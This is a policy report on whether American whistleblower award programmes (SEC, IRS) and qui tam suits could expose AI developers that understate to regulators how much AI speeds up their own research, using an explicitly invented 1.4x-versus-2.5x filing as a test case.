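# Whistleblower awards and qui tam suits as a check on false reports by AI developers

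## What AI developers report about their own research, and why a false report is hard to catch

A whistleblower award is money that a government pays to a person whose information leads to a successful enforcement action. The United States pays such awards for information about securities fraud, unpaid tax and some breaches of safety law. The False Claims Act, a Civil War statute, also lets private persons sue in the government's name over false claims on public money and keep part of what is recovered. The reasoning behind both is that people inside an organisation know things that the authorities don't, and stand to lose something by reporting them.

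Governments learn about the systems inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic largely from what those companies report. Some legislators and officials in Washington and Sacramento now want developers to disclose how far AI is taking over their research, and want the power to limit this automation. If a limit depended on that disclosure, a company could gain by reporting a lower figure than it believes is true. Would paying insiders to come forward expose such a false report?

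### Internal AI acceleration

*Internal AI acceleration* is how much faster a developer's own AI research goes because AI systems do part of it. It can be stated as a multiple. At 2x, a company does a year's worth of research in six months. At 1x, the AI systems make no difference.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), which came out of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, reports that leading companies already use their own AI systems for research and that each generation of systems helps to build the next. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* explains the worry that this could become a feedback loop. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, but a company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would then help to build better successors. In the extreme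 case, called *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems would build more capable successors with little or no human work. GovAI calls the evidence for a runaway loop preliminary.

People easily confuse the multiple, which is how many times as fast the whole work goes, with the share of the work that AI does. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed and the tasks follow one another. The whole then goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If AI does half the work ten times faster, the multiple is about 1.8. Even if AI did its half instantly, the multiple would be only 2, because the human half takes as long as before. A developer can therefore truthfully publish a large share and a modest multiple, and a rule that requires only one of these figures won't reveal the other.

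Estimates of how much AI progress has sped up are rough. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reported in Sweden that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had eleven weeks' access to Anthropic's internal research data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an uncertainty range from about 1.3x to 3x, and thought that AI's own research probably explained most of the gain.

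Governments have reason to care well before full automation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, explained why in a letter to the prime minister on November 30, 2026, summarised by Inc. Russia (2026). The institute said that if AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking, and undetected mistakes can shape the next generation of models. It also said it did not know when or how much progress would speed up, and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow it.

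### Why a developer might report less than it knows

A company has reasons to overstate how much AI speeds up its research, since a high figure impresses investors and recruits. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures of how much research their systems do. Proposals from November 2026 would give them a reason to understate the speedup.

Anthropic's chief executive made the most specific proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one (Common Dreams, 2026). Regulators could extend the wait, and Anthropic would try a 14-day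 version on itself, according to *Anthropic* in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (2026). Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

California's proposal came twelve days earlier, when Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations by a state agency and four outside experts. They include a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, and "transparency into automated AI R&D", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). One recommendation would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*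 notes that the recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a July bill on frontier AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Trahan's Republican co-author has not endorsed the changes. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects little support from the White House.

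None of these proposals, as publicly described, ties a legal consequence to a measured multiple. Amodei's wait would apply to powerful new models, and California's cap to a practice. But an official deciding whether to extend a wait or impose a cap will want to know how fast the loop is running, and the developer has the best evidence of that.

A company could gain a lot by reporting a low figure. At 2.5x, it does about seven and a half months of old-pace research in 90 days. It would lose some of that during a wait, though not all, since its older models would keep working. A rival that avoided the wait by understating its figure would pull ahead of an honest one. Stricter rules would also strengthen the motive to lie. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called Amodei's waiting periods "too fast", Common Dreams reported. If he is right that they would barely restrain anyone, they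 would give developers little reason to lie, but the tougher limits that critics want would give them more.

Anthropic's conduct can count as evidence against a motive to misreport, since the company voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, replied that Anthropic has supported exactly one federal bill, and that the bill would do none of what Amodei's essay describes. His point is about lobbying and does not show that Anthropic or any other developer has misreported anything, but it suggests that a company's public essays are a poor guide to how it will behave once a rule costs it money.

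In what follows, *understatement* means reporting less internal AI acceleration than the evidence in the developer's own files shows. A company that honestly estimates its acceleration at 1.4x and turns out to be wrong has not understated it.

### What the law requires today

The main American law in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). It relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies some power to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) lists recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to respond to.

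The California Legislature's *SB 53* sets three duties related to what developers report about their own research. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers the internal use of its models. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent (California Assembly, 2025). It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Under the act, these summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't compare them with the company's other statements.

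The act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their own frameworks. A statement is *material* if it is important enough to affect the decision of the person or agency that receives it. The ban does not apply to statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. As passed in 2025, the act caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it.

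That ban does not clearly cover a false acceleration figure. A company that misstated its research speed could argue that it had said nothing about catastrophic risk, which the act defines by deaths, injuries and property damage from particular kinds of event. The attorney general could answer that research speed is relevant to the chance of losing control of a model. A court would have to decide, and even if it agreed with the attorney general, the company could still invoke the good-faith exception.

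New York and Illinois have followed California, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and false statements count as violations.

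No American law in force appears to require developers to report a figure for internal AI acceleration. SB 53 contains no such requirement. California's two AI auditing statutes from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate auditors but do not oblige developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. No federal law requires companies to report even dangerous incidents, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) observed. The evidence for New York and Illinois is weaker because it consists of general descriptions that mention no such figure. The November recommendations also suggest that no such requirement exists, since California's experts would have had little reason to propose that companies disclose the computing power behind automated research if companies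 already had to disclose the result.

The July version of the federal bill would not have filled the gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with larger revenue and spending. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, large developers would report catastrophic risk from their models, including from internal use, and undergo a yearly audit of compliance with their own frameworks. The summary mentions no measure of research speed. It lists much heavier penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $10 million per violation per day when a developer breaches an emergency order.

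Counting penalties by the day makes a large difference. SB 53 reserves its fullest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Even if such a company were certain to be caught and fined the maximum of $1 million, it would lose less than one day's revenue. Under the federal formula, a single violation that lasted a full quarter could cost about $90 million. If the cap stays low, a company whose false figure is exposed would mainly face the delay it had hoped to avoid.

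### An invented example

Suppose a rule requires every large AI developer to report each quarter how much AI speeds up its own research, and a figure of 2x or more triggers a government review. A company files 1.4x, although its internal estimate for the same quarter is 2.5x. No such rule exists, so this report uses the invented case to test the American award systems.

According to the filing, three months of research produced as much as 4.2 months would have at the old pace. The internal estimate was 7.5 months. The threshold is six months, so the false number is material because the agency would have opened a review if it had received the true one.

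METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3x to 3x, would include both numbers. An outside expert examining the company's released models could not safely call 1.4x a lie. The filing is false because it contradicts a document or calculation inside the company. The people who can connect that evidence to the filing are *insiders*, meaning current or former employees or contractors with direct knowledge of the developer's work.

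### The ways an insider's knowledge can reach the government

A *tip* is information about a suspected violation that someone gives to an authority. It can be a bundle of files or a single sentence, and it doesn't have to prove the violation. For example, an engineer gives a tip by telling the agency that the company's own estimate was 2.5x in the quarter when it filed a figure of 1.4x.

A *whistleblower award*, or bounty, is a payment for a tip that led to a successful enforcement action. The authority usually sets it as a share of the *monetary sanctions* it collects, meaning the fines, penalties and repayments it orders a violator to pay. A low cap on penalties therefore keeps awards low too. SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, so a 10% award would be at most $100,000, for someone who may be giving up a career in the industry.

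An *award programme* is the scheme through which an agency receives tips, decides whether to act on them, and makes that payment. The engineer with the 2.5x estimate earns nothing if the agency decides not to act on the tip.

A *qui tam suit* gives the agency less control over that decision. A private person, called the *relator*, sues in the government's name and receives a share of any money recovered. The relator can sue only if a statute permits such suits and covers the wrong in question, so the engineer could not sue merely because a regulatory filing was false.

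*Retaliation protection* legally bars employers from punishing people for reporting, with remedies such as reinstatement or back pay if an employer does so anyway. At best, it leaves an engineer who reports about as well off as if they had stayed silent. SB 53 protects some employees in this way but offers no award.

### What a paid tip adds

An agency can enforce many rules without anyone's help, for example by sampling the water below a factory or weighing a lorry at the roadside. A developer's use of AI to speed up its own research leaves few traces that an agency could check this way. According to Inc. Russia's account of the AI Security Institute's letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models in their own laboratories for months before release, and may never release some of them. Outsiders often cannot verify whether a developer keeps within its own risk limits, and many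 of the statistics in the letter rest on the developers' own assessments.

Auditors and embedded evaluators are the obvious alternative to whistleblowers. Amodei wants evaluators with "employee-like access", and Anthropic has begun to work with some. In a September order, Newsom asked experts to consider outside verification of the reports that developers file under state law. If an evaluator inside the company sees the 2.5x estimate, no tip is needed. But evaluators depend on the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reported. Anthropic blacked out much of the material behind METR's November report. Evaluators must also know what to ask for, and a company that keeps two estimates can show them the lower one.

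An investigator with a tip knows where to look. An agency with legal power to demand documents could in principle find the 2.5x estimate by itself, but it would have to search the company's whole research record with no reason to suspect that quarter's filing more than any other. The engineer can name the file, the date and the people who discussed the estimate.

Payment affects whether an engineer speaks at all. Some people will report out of conscience without any money, and protection from retaliation makes doing so less risky. An award adds a financial incentive, though one worth less than its face value. An engineer who puts the chance of a successful case at one in five should value a $100,000 award at $20,000, and might wait years for it. If the same engineer holds shares in the company, a scandal could easily cost more than that. A percentage award at SB 53's penalty level would therefore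 probably sway few people who were not already close to speaking. An award at the level of the July federal bill might sway more, since a tenth of $90 million is $9 million, and a one-in-five chance of that is worth $1.8 million.

Larger awards would also attract people with weak grounds. Employees who had heard a high number in a meeting, or who disagreed with how the company measures its research, would have a reason to report an understatement when the dispute was only about method. Such disputes will be common because the quantity is so uncertain, and the agency would need people who could distinguish them from cases where a company believed the figure was 2.5x and reported 1.4x.

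## Securities whistleblower awards and AI companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock and bond markets, runs an award programme that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It has paid some whistleblowers tens of millions of dollars, and employees of AI companies can already use it. But it pays only for information about violations of securities law, which exists to protect investors. An engineer who knows that a company reported 1.4x to a safety agency when its own estimate was 2.5x would have to show that the company also misled investors.

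### From tip to award

An insider first sends the SEC a written tip, online or by post. Insiders who want to stay anonymous must file through a lawyer, and must still reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays an award. SEC staff decide whether to investigate the tip. Investigations are confidential, so the insider may hear nothing for years.

If an SEC case ends with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions, the agency posts a notice online. Anyone who volunteered original information in the case then has 90 days to claim an award, according to the SEC's programme page. Staff recommend granting or denying the claim, the claimant can object, and the commissioners issue a final order. A claimant can challenge a denial in a federal appeals court, but cannot challenge the size of an award that falls within the legal range.

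That range is 10% to 30% of the money collected, but the $1 million threshold depends on what the SEC orders the violator to pay, so a whistleblower can win a claim and still get nothing. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a person who explained complicated transactions to investigators and pointed them to key witnesses and documents, but received no award because the SEC had collected no money by the time of the final order. A large AI developer is unlikely to leave a penalty unpaid. Anthropic, for example, held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

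The SEC gives awards only for voluntary tips, so an engineer who hands over the 2.5x estimate only after the SEC asks about it earns nothing. The information must come from the insider's own knowledge or analysis, and it must have led to the successful case, which rules out tips that the enforcement staff never saw or never used. The insider must also send it to the SEC itself, so an engineer who told only an AI safety agency would have no claim. However, people who first report to another federal agency, or to their own company's compliance office, have 120 days to send the same information to the SEC and keep their original reporting date.

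Some of the people best placed to notice an understatement face extra limits on awards. The SEC generally won't reward lawyers for revealing a client's confidences. Compliance staff and internal auditors usually have to report a problem inside the company and wait 120 days before they can qualify. The compliance officer who typed 1.4x into the filing might therefore have to wait, unlike the researcher who calculated the 2.5x, and might also receive a smaller award for having taken part in the understatement.

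The significance of the information usually does the most to raise an award within the 10% to 30% range. Helping with the investigation and using the company's internal reporting channels also raise it, although the SEC doesn't require internal reporting. Unreasonable delay and involvement in the wrongdoing lower an award. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay and four because the whistleblower had participated in the misconduct or profited from it. An engineer who watched the company file low figures for two years before reporting it would risk a reduction for delay.

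When the SEC collects up to about $16.7 million, so that a 30% award would not exceed $5 million, it starts from the full 30% unless the whistleblower did something that counts against the award. It can still pay less if the whistleblower gave only limited help.

A whistleblower who earns an SEC award can also claim a share of the money from certain related cases, such as a federal prosecution based on the same information. The Dodd-Frank Act's list of authorities whose cases count omits AI safety regulators and includes state attorneys general only for criminal cases. A civil penalty under California's SB 53 would therefore not increase the award.

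### What the SEC has paid

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, though two people sent some 12,000 of them. About 11% of all tips concerned corporate disclosures and financial reports, the category that would include a tip about an AI company's statements to investors. That year, the SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people and issued final orders denying awards to 275, so about one in seven people who received a final decision got an award.

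A well-documented claim has better odds than one in seven. Some claimants had no real connection with the case they wanted a share of, and the SEC barred five people from the programme for repeated frivolous claims. But most tips never lead to a claim, because the SEC has to bring a case and win it first.

The totals below come from Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. The last row leaves out two people whose awards the SEC did not publish.

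| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.25 million |
| 2026, to August 10 | $88 million | 25 | $3.5 million |

The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Awards resumed later in the year, but three people, who received $50 million, $20 million and $7 million, took nearly 90% of the total. Fourteen others received less than $500,000 each. By the figures in Wang's article, the mean award was higher than in 2025, so the "historic low" in its headline could hold only if the few largest awards are excluded. The SEC published its fiscal 2025 report in February 2026, and its fiscal 2026 report does not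 seem to be out yet.

It is hard to tell how much of the decline reflects the SEC being less generous, because a few very large awards can swing the yearly totals. A single award of $279 million accounts for almost half of the 2023 figure. The programme isn't short of money. Awards come from a fund financed by sanctions on violators, which held $318.5 million at the end of fiscal 2025. But the SEC's staff shrank by 17% that year, as the law firm Outten & Golden (2026) noted, and with fewer investigators the agency will probably turn fewer tips into cases.

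Lawyers who represent whistleblowers disagree about the future of the SEC's program. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, told Wang that small awards and "overly technical denials" were self-defeating. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office and now a partner at Phillips & Cohen, said in the firm's statement, *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), that he saw reason for "cautious optimism." Both men work in a field that earns more when the SEC pays more in awards.

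For an engineer at an AI company, the recent denials matter more than the small size of the typical award, because they can change the engineer's estimate of the chance of being paid at all. An award's size depends mainly on the sanction, and a successful case against one of the world's most valuable companies could easily produce one of the rare large awards. Congress also set the minimum award at 10%, so the SEC cannot award less once a claim succeeds.

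Suppose the engineer expects a $50 million penalty and a 10% award of $5 million. At a one-in-ten chance of success, the tip has an expected value of $500,000. If the engineer sees a run of denials and lowers the estimate to about one in twenty, the expected value falls to $250,000, and the money may be years away. An employee with $5 million in company shares would lose $250,000 if the case pushed the share price down by 5%.

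### When a false figure misleads investors

Lying to an AI safety agency is not in itself a securities violation. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main antifraud rule, prohibits false statements and half-truths about material facts in connection with buying or selling securities. The SEC must also show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is *material* if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly changing the total mix of available information. Investors might care about the gap between 1.4x and 2.5x because a government review could delay the next model, or because faster research means better products sooner. The company could reply that neither effect would be large enough to change what anyone would pay for its shares.

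The case is weakest if the company files the 1.4x figure confidentially and tells investors nothing about its research speed. No investor would then have seen the false number, and the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. Macquarie owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil, and it did not discuss a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel. When its share price collapsed, an investor sued, arguing that SEC rules required the company to disclose the risk. The Court unanimously ruled that an omission violates that part of the rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

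After the ruling, the SEC can still enforce its disclosure rules, which require listed companies to describe significant risks and known trends. If executives knew that an honest filing would have triggered a review and delayed their next model, the SEC could argue that they had to tell shareholders about that risk. But a case about an incomplete report, without fraud, will often bring a smaller penalty and therefore a smaller whistleblower award.

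The securities case is stronger if the company also talks to investors about the subject. If it repeats the 1.4x in its annual report, the engineer's evidence contradicts a statement made directly to shareholders, and the main remaining question is whether the figure is material. If the company instead assures investors that it gives regulators accurate information about its research, the 2.5x estimate makes that assurance false. Courts often dismiss general promises to follow the law as too vague for anyone to rely on, so the outcome would depend heavily on the wording.

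A warning to investors can also be misleading. In 2023, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing misuse of its users' data as something that might happen when, they alleged, it already had. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the issue. By the appeals court's reasoning, shareholders might be able to sue an AI company that warned it "could" face penalties for inaccurate reports when it had already deliberately filed one.

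A dishonest company might report 2.5x to investors and 1.4x to the safety agency. Securities law fits this case poorly because investors have the true figure. The SEC would have to argue instead that the company hid from investors that it was deceiving a regulator and could face penalties and delays if caught. The contradiction would be valuable evidence for the safety agency, which might notice it just by reading the company's investor presentations.

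The SEC has punished a company for what it told the market about its dealings with a safety regulator. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. The charges cited, among other statements, its chief executive's assurance that there had been no gap in the certification of the plane's flight-control software. According to the SEC, Boeing had by then found documents suggesting that it had not told the Federal Aviation Administration everything. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the findings. A whistleblower whose tip led to a case of that size could receive $20 million to $60 million. However, the charges rested on Boeing's public assurances, and the SEC would have found it much harder to charge a company that had said nothing about the certification.

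### Why the SEC's AI cases have been about exaggeration

The best-known SEC cases about AI involve companies that overstated their AI capabilities. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors by claiming that its drive-through ordering system removed the need for human order-takers, when people had to step in on most orders. Presto paid no civil penalty.

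None of these settlements reached the $1 million threshold, so a whistleblower behind any of them would have received no award from the SEC. They are also a weak guide to how the SEC would treat understatement, because each company's exaggeration helped it sell something.

Older cases show that understating good news can also be fraud. In 1964, Texas Gulf Sulphur issued a press release playing down a rich ore discovery in Ontario, and the SEC sued. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders sued a company that had repeatedly denied being in merger talks before it announced a merger. The victims in such cases are people who sold their shares for too little. Similarly, shareholders who sold because a developer told them that AI was barely speeding up its research could claim losses. They would need to show that the developer said so publicly.

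### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. The company first had to file a detailed prospectus with the SEC, and it must now publish quarterly and annual reports that its chief executive and chief financial officer certify. It therefore makes far more statements to investors that an internal document could contradict than it did as a private company.

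Investors in a share offering also have rights that *Macquarie* did not affect. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets them sue if a registration statement omits a material fact that the rules required, and they don't have to prove intent to deceive. Whistleblowers get no award from these private suits, but they can from SEC cases. The SEC can use another section of the act against a company that raises money with a misleading statement, and under part of that section it only has to prove negligence.

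The prospectus makes the speed of AI-led research part of the case for buying the shares. Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI system, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that the average daily volume of code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. The company also told investors that its internal use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development", as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan and understands Anthropic to claim that it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement. A company that sells its shares this way could hardly argue that investors don't care how fast its research is going.

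An outsider could not tell from the published numbers alone that a reported multiple was too low. Suppose writing code makes up 30% of the work of AI research. If Claude does 90% of the coding instantly, it takes over 27% of the work, and the research goes 1/0.73 times as fast, or just under 1.4x. So a company could publish the 90% figure and report 1.4x to a regulator without an obvious contradiction. Anthropic also told investors that Claude runs experiments, processes training data and automates evaluations, which would raise the true multiple, but no outsider could say by how much. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", and that Anthropic acknowledged in it that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems no third party has verified.

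Another passage is closer to the invented example. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it might soon reach its own threshold of "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress" but had not identified any current model as having passed it. There is no evidence that this was untrue. If a company made such a statement after its own evaluators had concluded that a model had passed the threshold, an insider would have a securities tip about internal AI acceleration and would not need to involve a safety regulator.

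Anthropic also disclosed that it had sometimes been slow to notice significant acceleration in the past and might be again. This disclosure would help it defend an honest mistake, since investors knew measurements could lag, but it would not help executives who had read the evaluators' conclusion before they signed the filing.

Other warnings in the prospectus are broader. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the 335 pages deals with risks, including the possibility that new models arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them properly. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A court might well find that promise too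 general to support a fraud case, but that objection would not apply to a specific false statement about whether a model had completed a safety evaluation.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has passed judgment on the accuracy of the prospectus. SEC staff review such documents for gaps and unclear disclosures, but they don't inspect a company's training logs. Shareholders also have little power to demand better information, because the co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

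The listing also changes what an Anthropic employee stands to lose. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. An employee who exposes a false filing during those months may see the price of unsold shares fall. But an employee who waits to report and sells first, while knowing about a serious undisclosed fraud, could be guilty of insider trading. Waiting could also shrink the award, because the SEC cuts awards for unreasonable delay.

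### Companies that have not listed

OpenAI is still private, so it doesn't have to publish the regular reports that Anthropic now owes investors. It filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026 and is expected to list by early 2027, according to Saini and Wang in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*.

Rule 10b-5 still applies, because shares in a private company are securities too. In April 2025, the SEC sued Albert Saniger, founder of the private shopping-app company Nate, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers did it by hand. An OpenAI insider could likewise report to the SEC false statements about research speed in a presentation to investors or in documents for a sale of employees' shares. But fewer people see such documents, so the engineer who knows the internal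 estimate may not know what the company told its investors.

A case against a listed company can also be weak. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta have been listed for years, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). All three have large businesses besides frontier AI. A wrong figure for research speed is less likely to change what investors would pay for a company that earns most of its money from advertising than for one that sells little besides AI.

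### Agreements that keep employees quiet

Employees who believe that a contract forbids reporting may not report, even for an award. The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, prohibits anyone from impeding a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't have to prove that the agreement silenced anyone.

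The rule applies to private companies. In September 2023, Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 to settle charges that its severance agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award, though they could still report. The same month, the investment firm D. E. Shaw agreed to pay $10 million for having required many departing employees to declare, before receiving deferred pay, that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. In January 2024, JPMorgan's brokerage arm paid $18 million over agreements with clients.

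OpenAI faced similar accusations a few months later. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing employees risked losing their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars, if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released most former employees from those terms. In July, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC and written to its chair. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to waive their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to investigate and fine OpenAI for each improper agreement.

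OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, pressed the company about the agreements and in 2025 introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. The SEC does not appear to have announced any enforcement action over the complaint. It does not normally comment on investigations, so it may have found no violation, accepted the changes OpenAI had made as sufficient, or never pursued the matter.

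Even if strictly applied, Rule 21F-17 would leave a gap at AI companies. The rule protects communication with the SEC about possible securities violations, so it would cover an engineer who told the SEC that Anthropic or OpenAI had misled investors about its research. It would not stop a company from using a confidentiality agreement against that engineer for telling a state emergency office that the company had filed 1.4x instead of 2.5x. Unless another law protected that second report, the engineer would be safer going to the SEC than to the agency that received the false number.

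## Awards for tips about false tax returns, ship records and vehicle defect reports

The SEC can reward the engineer only if the company misled its investors. Three other American programmes pay for tips about records that a regulated party writes for the government: tax returns, the oil logs that ships must keep, and carmakers' reports of safety defects. Officials can't easily check these records from outside, so the programmes are the closest working models for reports by AI developers. None of them would pay for a tip about a false acceleration figure, but they show what evidence has been enough to expose a false record and how long whistleblowers waited for their awards.

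### Tax returns

Congress first authorised payments to tax informants in 1867. These payments are discretionary, and courts found they had essentially no power to review a refusal, according to a history by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. In 2006, Congress added a second kind of award that the IRS must pay. Both kinds are now in section 7623 of the tax code.

The mandatory award applies when the IRS acts on a person's information and collects money as a result. Under the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 7623*, the person receives 15% to 30% of the proceeds, depending on how much they contributed to the case. More than $2 million must be in dispute, and if the taxpayer is an individual, their gross income must have exceeded $200,000 in at least one of the years concerned. The IRS can still make a discretionary award in a smaller case.

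Whistleblowers must submit their information under penalty of perjury. The maximum award falls to 10% if the case rests mainly on allegations from the news media, a hearing or a government report, unless the whistleblower was the original source. A whistleblower who planned and initiated the tax evasion may get a reduced award, and gets nothing if convicted for that role.

A whistleblower who disagrees with an IRS award decision has 30 days to appeal to the US Tax Court and can contest the size of the award, which SEC whistleblowers generally cannot do. In September 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that the IRS had wrongly blocked millions of dollars for a whistleblower who helped it catch Wall Street firms (Farrell, 2025, *DC Circ. Backs Whistleblower In IRS Award Dispute*).

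The best-known recipient is Bradley Birkenfeld, a former banker at the Swiss bank UBS, who told the American authorities how the bank helped rich clients hide money from the IRS. He went to prison for his own part in the scheme, but the IRS still paid him $104 million of the $125.4 million it paid to all whistleblowers in 2012.

The IRS paid $123.5 million in whistleblower awards in the year to September 2024, on $474.7 million of collected proceeds. These figures come from the IRS Whistleblower Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the latest available. The waiting times below come from The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *FY 2024 at the IRS Whistleblower Office*.

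| Fiscal year 2024 | Discretionary awards | Mandatory awards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of awards | 84 | 21 |
| Total paid | $3.0 million | $120.5 million |
| Average award | about $36,000 | about $5.7 million |
| Share of proceeds | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| Average time from claim to payment | 9.8 years | 10.9 years |

Most claims do not lead to an award. The office received 5,660 submissions that year and opened almost 15,000 claims from them, because it generally opens one for each taxpayer a whistleblower names. It closed 13,221 claims and paid awards on 700, about 5%. It denied 73% because they contained nothing the IRS could act on.

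The IRS also denied about 2,060 claims that it thought raised valid issues, almost three for each claim it paid. In 1,451 of these, it lacked the resources to justify pursuing the sums involved, and in the other 613 the legal deadline for assessing the tax had passed or was too close. A good tip about an acceleration figure could fail in the same way at an agency with few people who understand how AI companies measure their research.

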